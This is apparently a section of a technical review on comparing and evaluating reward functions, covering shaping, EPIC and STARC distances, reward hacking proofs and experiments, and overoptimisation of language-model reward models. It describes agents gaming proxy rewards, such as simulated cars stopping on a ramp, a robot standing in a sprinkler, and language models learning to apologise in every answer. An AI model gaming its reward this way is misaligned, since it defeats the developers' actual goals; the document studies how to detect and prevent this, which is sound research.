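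The results are also hard to transfer to rewards written by language models. In PointMaze, policies trained on rewards at a distance of 0.40 to 0.57 from the true reward did very poorly. The rewards in Field and colleagues' study had correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 with the expert reward, which correspond to Pearson distances of 0.59 to 0.51, yet policies trained on them completed more rotations than the expert's. Part of the difference may be shaping, which those correlations don't remove. The studies also use different reference rewards. In PointMaze, the reference is the true reward, which also scores the policies, so a policy trained on a distant reward is unlikely to score well. In Field and colleagues' study, the reference is one expert's attempt at a reward for the task, and a separate fitness function scores the policies, so a reward can be far from the expert's and still produce a better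 policy.

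## Why can rewards at distance zero train differently?

EPIC and STARC compare how two rewards rank policies. They can't measure how easily an agent learns from each reward, because they remove shaping, which designers add to make learning easier. Two rewards can therefore be at distance zero even though an agent trained on one learns a good policy and an agent trained on the other, with the same algorithm and number of steps, learns nothing.

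### A corridor of 20 cells

Suppose an agent starts in the first cell of a 20-cell corridor. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the last cell, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. It can step forward or back, except in the first cell, where it can only step forward. The direct route takes 19 steps.

At first the agent moves at random, and a random walk takes 19² = 361 steps on average to reach the end. If every episode stops after 50 steps, the agent reaches the end in about 1.3% of episodes. After 20 episodes, there is a 77% chance that it has never received a reward and so has had nothing to learn from.

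Now add shaping with the potential Φ = −d, where d is the number of steps left to the goal. With a discount of 0.99, a forward step from distance d adds

0.99·(−(d − 1)) + d = 0.99 + 0.01d

and a backward step adds 0.01d − 0.99. Every forward step now brings between 1.00 and 1.18 in shaping, and every backward step costs between 0.81 and 0.98.

A Q-learning agent stores an estimate Q of the return for each action in each state. After every move, it shifts that estimate part of the way (here a tenth) towards the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate in the next state. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. A backward step gets a negative estimate the first time the agent tries it, so the agent steps backward at most once from each cell on its way to the goal. It reaches the goal after 37 steps on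 average, nearly always in its first episode. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is zero.

### Shaping as a head start

Reward shaping works here by changing where learning begins. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, credits Wiewiora (2003) with proving that, if the agent stores a separate estimate for each state, shaping with Φ is equivalent to starting the estimates at Φ and training on the original reward. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) notes that this assumes both agents learn from the same experience. An agent in the corridor could therefore start its estimates at −d and learn just as fast from the sparse reward. No distance between rewards can capture this effect, because the starting estimates are part of the agent, not the reward.

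Good shaping can also fail with the wrong starting estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested Q-learning on a 25 × 25 grid with what should be the ideal potential, the optimal return from each state. Every optimal move then earns 0, and every other move earns less. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before it can tell which is best. If they start too low, a bad action can look good just because the agent tried it first.

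In general, the first update raises an estimate if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the starting value. Lowering the discount to 0.9 in the corridor leaves the distance between the sparse and shaped rewards at zero, but a backward step taken d steps from the goal then adds 0.1d − 0.9, which is positive when d is greater than 9. An agent that happens to step back there gets a positive reward and keeps doing it until it explores at random and finds that stepping forward gives a higher reward.

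Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every state that doesn't end the episode. In this corridor, adding 10 lowers the reward for every ordinary move by 1, so forward steps earn a positive reward again and backward steps a negative one. But the final step into the goal now earns 1 − 9 = −8, which discourages the agent from finishing. Müller and Kudenko warn about this side effect, although the policy ordering doesn't change.

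Shaping can also make learning worse. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents safe while they learn, tested two kinds of potential-based shaping in a grid world. With one learning algorithm, the first kind made training slightly unstable and led to a suboptimal policy. With another, it led to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. The second kind improved the results of both algorithms.

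### How much experience shaping saves

The theorem that potential shaping preserves the policy ordering doesn't show that shaping helps the agent learn. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this distinction and reviews the partial results on when shaping helps. Laud and DeJong (2003) explained the benefit by the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and a reward from which the agent can learn something about that action. In the corridor, shaping cuts this number from as many as 19 to one. They showed that when the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region instead of the size of the whole environment.

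Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proved a more detailed result in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, starting with an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The designer gives it a rough guess of the optimal return from each state, which may be too low by a factor of at most β. The algorithm scales its bonuses by this guess and caps its own estimate of the return at β times the guess.

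The cap lets the agent rule out parts of the environment. Suppose the best return from the start is 10, the guess for everything to the right is at most 6, and β is 1.5. Going right can then return at most 9. Once the agent has gone right often enough to learn this, it stops doing so and never visits the states it could reach only that way.

Gupta and colleagues bound how much less total return the agent gets while learning than an optimal policy would. The main term grows with the square root of the number of states that the guess can't rule out, rather than the total number of states as in the original algorithm. Ruling out half the states therefore lowers this term by about 29%, before counting any gain from smaller bonuses.

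The simulations fit this explanation. The guess helped much more in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and could ignore one side than in a corridor with only one direction to explore. Guesses that were off by a factor of up to 1.5 worked about as well as more accurate ones, but very poor guesses slowed learning. However, the algorithm uses the guess only for bonuses and caps and never adds it to the reward, so the theorem doesn't show how much potential-based shaping would help.

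Canonaco and colleagues analysed potential shaping itself, but in a setting where the environment is already known and the optimal returns only have to be calculated. Shaping can therefore save computation in this setting, but not experience. Each round of calculation multiplies the largest possible error by the discount γ. If a potential halves the initial error, it saves about 69 rounds at γ = 0.99, whatever the required accuracy.

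They also showed that shaping acts as a baseline in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. A baseline is a number the algorithm subtracts from each return to reduce noise without changing the average direction of the adjustment. An algorithm that already learns a good baseline may therefore gain little from shaping.

### The best reward for a limited agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, measure fitness over the agent's whole life, including its mistakes while learning. An agent with a limited lifetime may therefore do better with a reward other than the fitness function, though an agent with unlimited time could learn from the fitness function directly.

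Singh and colleagues' first experiment used a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it wasn't hungry. They tested 3,240 rewards, each assigning one value to each combination of hunger and thirst, and ran a Q-learning agent for a lifetime of 75,000 steps under each reward.

| Condition | Fitness | Best reward found |
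|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The fitness function ignores thirst, but every reward function that beat the best one without a thirst term penalised the agent for being thirsty while hungry. The best penalty was 0.04. With a much larger penalty, the agent was so well rewarded for drinking that it didn't eat often enough.

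This experiment also included rewards at distance zero from each other. One group of rewards gave a positive value for not being hungry and 0 otherwise. Another group could use any two values, such as 1 for not being hungry and −0.05 for being hungry. As long as not being hungry has the higher value, all these rewards differ only by positive scaling and a constant shift, which don't change the ordering of policies when the agent's life isn't divided into episodes. Yet even the best reward in the first group did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that the agent needed negative rewards to explore. If its value estimates start near zero, a negative reward makes every action it has tried look worse than those it hasn't.

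In the second experiment, the agent had to open a box and eat the food inside on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 rewards still favoured opening boxes. The agent with this reward learned to open boxes during the first half and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared, while an agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn to open them.

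In both experiments, the best reward differs from the fitness function by more than shaping and scale, so the EPIC distance between them would be positive. Training an agent on a reward at a positive distance from the designer's goal can therefore achieve that goal better than training on the goal itself.

### Rewards that fit one learning algorithm

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested whether the best reward depends on the agent. They did so because most of the 24 practitioners they surveyed designed rewards by trial and error, which can produce a reward that suits one algorithm and its settings but works badly with others.

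Booth and colleagues used a similar task with food and water, in episodes of 200 steps. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, ranked the rewards by the fitness the agents accumulated during training, and repeated this with different learning rates and discounts. Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings was 0.11 for two learning rates, and between 0.04 and 0.12 for different discounts. A correlation of 0.11 means that only about 55% of pairs of rewards were in the same order in both rankings.

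The learning-rate result is more relevant here, because changing the discount can also change which policy is best. But many of the 5,196 rewards probably don't specify the right behaviour, since the filtering removed only the obviously wrong ones.

A second test compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by people. All 107 rewards led to the right optimal policy at least when food and water were close together. The correlation between algorithms was 0.25 for the most similar pair and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five pairs. Differences in the behavior the rewards favor are less likely to explain these low correlations.

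Some of the disagreement is noise, because each score was an average of only ten runs. For example, one reward scored 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with the algorithm A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still large and statistically significant, but about half its original size.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the task. All but one shaped the reward, although the available algorithms could learn without shaping. Twenty-two people tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092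 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, but the participants had only an hour and tried four rewards on average, so they may also have picked badly.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a language model's reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy is a poor predictor of how fast a language model will learn from the reward model. During training, the language model generates answers to a prompt and becomes more likely to give those with above-average scores. If all its likely answers get nearly the same score, it learns very little, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

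They measure this by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers the language model currently gives to a prompt. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores. They prove, for a simplified language model, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers in the wrong order but gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest.

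In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a strong existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others to imitate its preferences. The five correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. The researchers also made a perfectly accurate reward model by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. With all scores on a common scale, this model had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained models.

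The language model improved more slowly on the squeezed scores than on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to train the language model.

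The squeezed scores are a perfect match only by rank. Squeezing changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, so the EPIC distance may not be zero. Halving every score would keep the distance at zero but could still affect training, because developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. If the rewards are half as large, the same penalty counts twice as much relative to the reward.

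Accuracy matters more in longer training. With less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall, because the language model learned to exploit their errors. Accuracy is also enough if a developer only uses the reward model to pick the best of several answers. No reward model was best for every language model that Razin and colleagues tried, since a reward model's scores can vary a lot across one language model's answers and hardly at all across another's.

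### What a search for rewards selects

An automated search that trains a policy on each candidate rewards both a good aim and easy learning. Cardenoso and Caarls write its goal as

r* = argmax F(L(r))

where L is the learning algorithm, L(r) is the agent it trains on the reward r, and F is the fitness function. Because L is part of the formula, the search can prefer one reward to another at distance zero from it. In the corridor, a search with a budget of 20 episodes per candidate would usually pick the shaped reward over the sparse one.

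The same applies to Eureka, which trained every candidate with one algorithm, PPO, for a fixed number of steps. A winning reward could correlate weakly with the expert's because it guides the agent differently, even if both eventually lead to the same behaviour. Booth and colleagues' results also suggest that the winning reward's lead might not carry over to a different algorithm. To test this, researchers could train new policies on both rewards with several algorithms and for many more steps. If the lead shrinks with longer training, ease of learning probably explains at least part of it.

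### When shaping changes the aim

Even potential shaping can change which policy is best if an episode ends in a state whose potential isn't zero, because the agent's actions affect where the episode ends, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes.

Suppose the corridor also has a door in the first cell that gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. With a discount of 0.99, the agent should take the door, because walking to the goal returns only 0.99¹⁸ = 0.83. If we add the distance-based potential and count the door as 20 steps from the goal, the door's potential is −20. Taking the door then returns 2 − 19.8 + 19 = 1.2, but walking to the goal returns 0.83 + 19 = 19.83, so the agent skips the door. Setting the door's potential to zero raises the return for taking it to 21, so the agent correctly takes the door.

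EPIC would give a distance of zero even with the wrong potential, because the two reward formulas differ only by shaping. If the process continued forever behind the door, the shaping would add another 0.2 to the reward at each step, and these additions would make up the missing 19.8. But the episode ends at the door, so the agent never receives them.

Time limits cause the same problem, because they can stop an episode in any state. In 2017, Grześ proposed setting the potential to zero at the last step of every episode. This restores the original ordering, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that every episode that misses the goal then has the same return. In the original corridor without the door, an agent that runs out of time one step from the goal gets a total of 19, the same as if it had ended near the start. An algorithm that learns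 only from the returns of whole episodes gets no guidance until the agent first reaches the goal.

Canonaco and colleagues prove that in tasks with a single goal, shaping preserves the ordering of all policies that reach it within the time limit, even without this correction. For other tasks, they show how long episodes must be to preserve the optimal policy. With a discount of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, potentials between 0 and 19, and a gap of 0.1 between the best and second-best policies, about 705 steps are enough. The time limit needed to preserve the whole ordering depends on the smallest gap between any two policies. If policies can choose actions at random, that gap can be arbitrarily small, so no finite limit is long enough.

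Gupta and colleagues say that potential shaping is rare in practice and that most hand-designed rewards may change the optimal policy. In a study by Booth and colleagues, 16 of the 30 participants submitted a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour when food and water were in opposite corners. One participant reasoned that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry and set the values accordingly. The best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever.

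## Does a high correlation make a reward safe to optimise?

A reward that correlates strongly with the true one can still train a bad policy. The correlation is an average over many transitions, but training steers the policy towards the few with the highest reward, where the two rewards may differ.

Suppose an agent has a single state and 1,000 actions. The true reward is 1 for half the actions and 0 for the other half. A proxy, meaning a reward that developers use in place of the true one, matches the true reward except on one worthless action, to which it assigns 5. With equal weight on all actions, the covariance of the two rewards is 0.2475 and their standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.52, so the correlation is 0.95. The mean squared error is 0.025. Yet an agent that maximises the proxy chooses that worthless action at every step, receiving a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 0 each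 time. Choosing actions at random would give an average true reward of 0.5 per step.

Removing shaping does not help, because in a single state shaping can only add the same constant to every reward. The EPIC distance is 0.15. STARC's worst-case guarantee still holds, but only because the constant in that guarantee is at least 6.5 for this environment.

The direction of an error matters more than its size. If the proxy assigns the faulty action a reward of 1.1 instead of 5, the correlation rises to 0.998 and the agent still does nothing useful. If the proxy gives it −100, the correlation drops to 0.19, but the agent avoids a worthless action and gets a reward of 1 per step. Mirage, the misleading reward in Gleave and colleagues' maze, erred in the harmful direction, by overrating.

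### Unhackable rewards

Reward hacking means that an agent does well under the proxy reward and badly under the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is impossible. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other, and unhackable otherwise. The definition allows ties in expected return, so an unhackable proxy might ignore some distinctions that the true reward makes.

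In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward for each is 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which set of rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. This gives a return of 1.5 under the true reward and 0.5 under the proxy. Cleaning only the attic gives 1 under both, so switching to it raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

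Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. The geometry behind the policy-ordering theorem shows why. Let u and v be the unit vectors along which the two returns increase fastest, and let θ be the angle between them. From a policy inside the region, a small step in the direction u − v changes the first return in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the second in proportion to cos θ − 1, so the first rises and the second falls unless θ is zero.

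Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not avoid the problem. Both sets still contain a small region in which the policy can change in any direction. But if the set of policies is finite, as it is for the robot that doesn't act at random, there are always unhackable pairs of reward functions that are neither equivalent nor trivial.

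Almost any proxy a developer could write is therefore hackable, even one whose only error is 0.001 on a single action. We need to know how much true return an agent could lose and how likely training is to cause that loss, not just whether the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues suggest two softer definitions. One ignores pairs of policies whose true returns differ by less than some threshold, which is close to what STARC's regret measures. The other counts how many policies are in the wrong order, much as TAC does for trajectories. They also note that their original definition includes policies with a high true return and a low proxy return, which training is unlikely to find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the original definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward.

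### Hacking despite a positive correlation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested how often imperfect proxy rewards cause harm in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained agents of different sizes on each. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward. With four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly as the networks grew.

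In one traffic task, the proxy reward measured average speed instead of commute time. Agents with small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the other cars. Agents with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. This kept the highway cars, which outnumbered those on the ramp, moving fast, but the passengers on the ramp never arrived.

Only one of the four proxies that put the wrong weights on the right quantities caused a drop in the true reward. Three of the four that measured a different quantity caused a drop, as did the one that monitored only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and the paper counts a Riverraid proxy as harmless although longer training on it lowered the true reward.

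Pan and colleagues then computed the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes, for agents early in training and for trained agents. Hacking occurred even when the correlation was clearly positive. Correlations were lower for the trained agents but still high, and only one of the four settings tested had a negative correlation. The correlation did give some indication of the risk, because the most strongly correlated pairs showed no hacking and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most.

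### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this pattern to define reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

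The first condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the negative of the true reward. A learned reward that fits well on data from the base policy should meet this condition. A low error on training data does not rule out hacking, because that error depends little on behaviour that is rare in the data.

The definition leads to a bound. Let J_R and J_P be a policy's average true and proxy reward per step (with later steps discounted), and σ_R and σ_P the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy π₀. For any policy π that visits only states and actions that π₀ also visits,

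(J_R(π) − J_R(π₀)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [(J_P(π) − J_P(π₀)) / σ_P − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far π's occupancy is from that of the base policy π₀. A policy's occupancy is the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. χ² equals the ratio of π's share to π₀'s share, averaged over the pairs that π visits, minus 1.

The proof splits the rescaled proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy can shift that mean by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any proxy gain beyond this bound must come from the true reward.

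In the example with 1,000 actions, let the base policy choose all actions equally often. The last column is the proxy reward minus the penalty that the bound implies, σ_P √((1 − r²) χ²).

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step | χ² | Proxy minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions equally often | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0 | 0.505 |
| The 500 good actions equally often | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
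| The faulty action every time | 0 | 5 | 999 | 0.01 |

The penalty puts the three policies in the right order. For the policy that uses only good actions, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.34 per step, and the actual gain is 0.5. For the policy that repeats the faulty action, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.5025, and the actual loss is 0.5. The penalty limits the exploitation but does not end it. The policy that scores highest under the penalised proxy still takes the faulty action about 4% of the time and earns a true reward of about 0.96.

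The bound gives no protection against an error that the base policy never encounters, because χ² is infinite for any policy that does encounter it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments no policy has a guaranteed gain, even though some policy would improve both the proxy and the true reward. Optimising the penalised proxy there avoids hacking but is not guaranteed to improve the true reward. Setting the penalty also requires estimating the correlation r, which means scoring a sample of the base policy's behaviour with the true reward.

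### Penalising actions or occupancy

The usual penalty for moving a chatbot away from its base model is the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old models' probabilities for each answer. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes to this penalty.

First, Laidlaw and colleagues would compare occupancies instead of action probabilities. Suppose an agent nearly always starts in a state where the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1. It can move to a second state, where these values are reversed, but can never leave it. The base policy has a 1% chance of moving at each step, and a new policy has a 2% chance. At a discount of 0.99, the share of time in the second state rises from about one half to about two thirds. The proxy return rises and the true return falls, although the action probabilities have changed by only one percentage point. Laidlaw and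 colleagues prove that, for a very general class of penalties on action probabilities and any correlation below 1, the penalty fails in some environment like this.

The choice makes no difference for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, because its answers do not affect which prompts it receives. It matters for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Second, they would replace KL divergence with χ², which penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. In the example with 1,000 actions, the KL divergence from the base policy is 0.69 for using only the good actions and 6.9 for repeating the faulty one. The second figure is 10 times the first, compared with 999 times for χ².

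They tested these ideas on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, a chatbot, and a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered to it. In the insulin task, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy emphasises cost, roughly the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version. In all five tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down when an agent optimised the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best version of each kind of penalty.

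| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not tested |

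Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the base policy. Penalising actions gave little or no improvement on the pandemic and insulin tasks, while penalising occupancy improved on the base policy in all four tasks where the two penalties differ. In the traffic task, a variant of the occupancy penalty that compared only the states visited did worse than the action penalty.

These figures are favourable to all the penalties, because the researchers chose the strength of each one based on the true reward that resulted. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to rely on the theory to choose the strength. Occupancy is also harder to penalise, because a second network has to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the base policy.

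*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same idea of a correlated proxy. Its method trains a policy against every plausible proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, rather than a single proxy.

### When optimisation starts to hurt

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies when in training the true return begins to fall. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper measures the distance between two rewards by the angle θ from the argument about unhackable rewards. This angle is a STARC distance.

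They picture training as a path through the region of policies, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If θ is below 90 degrees and the path starts inside the region, the true return rises at first. When the path reaches a face of the region, it has to turn and run along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy return, but it may lower the true return.

The example with 1,000 actions shows this. An agent that starts by choosing every action with equal probability makes the good actions and the faulty one more likely, until it never takes the other worthless actions. It then takes good actions 99% of the time and the faulty one 1% of the time, and its true reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.99. After that, it can raise the proxy return only by taking the faulty action more often and the good ones less, so its true reward falls to zero.

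Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Suppose the path runs at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction may be up to θ from the proxy's on the opposite side, so its angle to the path may be as large as φ + θ. If that angle exceeds 90 degrees, the true return may be falling. The rule is therefore to stop training when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its largest possible value.

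In the example, θ is 17.7 degrees and sin θ is 0.30. After the turn, the proxy rises at 0.24 of its steepest rate, which is below sin θ, so the rule stops training at a true reward of 0.99. Since cos θ equals the correlation r here, sin θ is √(1 − r²), the same factor as in Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. But the rule needs a reliable upper limit on θ. With an assumed limit of 14 degrees, training would have continued to the faulty action.

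Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on grid worlds and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of random rewards and mixed them in varying proportions to produce proxies at different angles from the true reward. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure includes any fall from the peak, even if the final policy was still much better than the random starting policy. Falls were less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small.

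The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as further optimisation would lower any reward within the angle θ, even if it would raise most of the others. The loss was smaller at small angles. The rule suits tasks where a fall would be very harmful, but for many others, stopping early may lose more reward than it protects.

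### Reward models for language models

Researchers who train language models on a learned reward call the same pattern overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a test that Gao and colleagues devised. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human preferences and labels the training data for smaller proxy models. As a language model trains on a proxy, its proxy score almost always keeps rising, but its gold score rises at first and then often falls. Larger proxies and more data reduce the problem.

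*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the fall to training that pushes the language model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's data. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an error that is rare under the base model may become common after optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. This error may barely affect results on a test set with few apologies, but a language model trained on that reward can learn to apologise in every answer.

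Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment also used a larger reward model as the true reward. The usual KL penalty raised the true score from 16.37 to 16.81, and the χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. That 0.13 difference is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so it is weak evidence for switching to the χ² penalty.

Studies that test whether agreement predicts training outcomes mostly measure agreement by the reward model's accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with the quality of the resulting policies, and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce different policies.

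*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models did at best-of-N sampling, a milder form of optimisation in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. For reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the language model and the reward model came from the same family of models.

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound suggests why best-of-N is easier to predict. Picking the best of N answers makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so χ² is at most N − 1. In the example with 1,000 actions, picking the action with the highest proxy reward from 16 random draws selects the faulty one 1.6% of the time, giving a true reward of 0.98. With 1,000 draws, it selects the faulty action 63% of the time and the true reward falls to 0.37. Reinforcement learning without a penalty has no such limit. Accuracy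 also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, that spread affected how fast language models learned.

Two studies report measures that predict training results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and reports a significantly higher correlation than other benchmarks with the results of both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy only weakly predicted training results, but a score that also checks whether the reasons are sound had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. In both studies, the researchers who proposed the measure also produced the evidence for it, so it needs independent confirmation. But the R-Align result makes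 sense, because a reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason, such as an answer's length, can score well on a test and still reward wrong answers once a language model learns to exploit that reason.

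## How can one find out what two rewards disagree about?

An EPIC distance of 0.30 could come from small errors on every transition or large errors on a few. In the two-state example, the distance between R and the altered reward is 0.30 only because the altered reward gives 0.6 for staying at x, but nobody could tell that from the distance alone. Researchers can locate a disagreement by comparing the behaviour the two rewards produce or by examining the rewards themselves.

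### Cross-evaluation

Cross-evaluation means training a policy on each reward, then scoring every policy under both rewards and under the task's fitness function. The table shows four possible results, with invented numbers, for an expert reward and a machine-written one. On each measure, 0 is the score of a random agent and 100 is the best score anyone has achieved.

| Case | Policy trained on | Score under expert reward | Score under machine reward | Fitness |
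|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless difference | Expert reward | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| | Machine reward | 98 | 100 | 91 |
| Machine reward has a different aim | Expert reward | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| | Machine reward | 35 | 100 | 50 |
| Expert reward is flawed | Expert reward | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| | Machine reward | 35 | 100 | 90 |
| Expert reward is hard to learn from | Expert reward | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| | Machine reward | 95 | 100 | 90 |

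In the first case, both policies do well under both rewards, so the difference between the rewards has little effect on the final behaviour. In the second and third cases, each policy does badly under the other reward. These two cases have the same reward scores, so only the fitness shows which reward leads away from the task. If both policies had a fitness of 90, the rewards would probably disagree about something the fitness function doesn't measure, such as energy use.

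The last two cases have the same fitness values, so task scores alone could not distinguish them. But in the last case, the policy trained on the machine reward also scores higher under the expert reward, 95 compared with 60. No policy can beat the optimal one, so training on the expert reward must not have found the best policy for it, and the expert's aim may be fine. This check can miss the problem if training goes badly on both rewards.

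Cross-evaluation also depends on a good fitness function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example from Assistax, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot cares for a patient. A policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward but scored poorly under a second reward that represents the patient's preferences. At one point, the robot pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Contact force is hard to see, so watching videos is not a reliable substitute for the second reward. On Assistax, the two raters' judgements of whether the robot had completed its task correlated only 0.36 with the benchmark score.

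Training takes the most computation. In their Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues trained five agents on each reward and scored 125 episodes. In their earlier study with the food-and-water grid, they used three learning algorithms with 18 settings each and ten random seeds, for a total of 540 training runs per reward. Using several algorithms makes a result less likely to depend on one of them, but this many runs is practical only in a very small environment.

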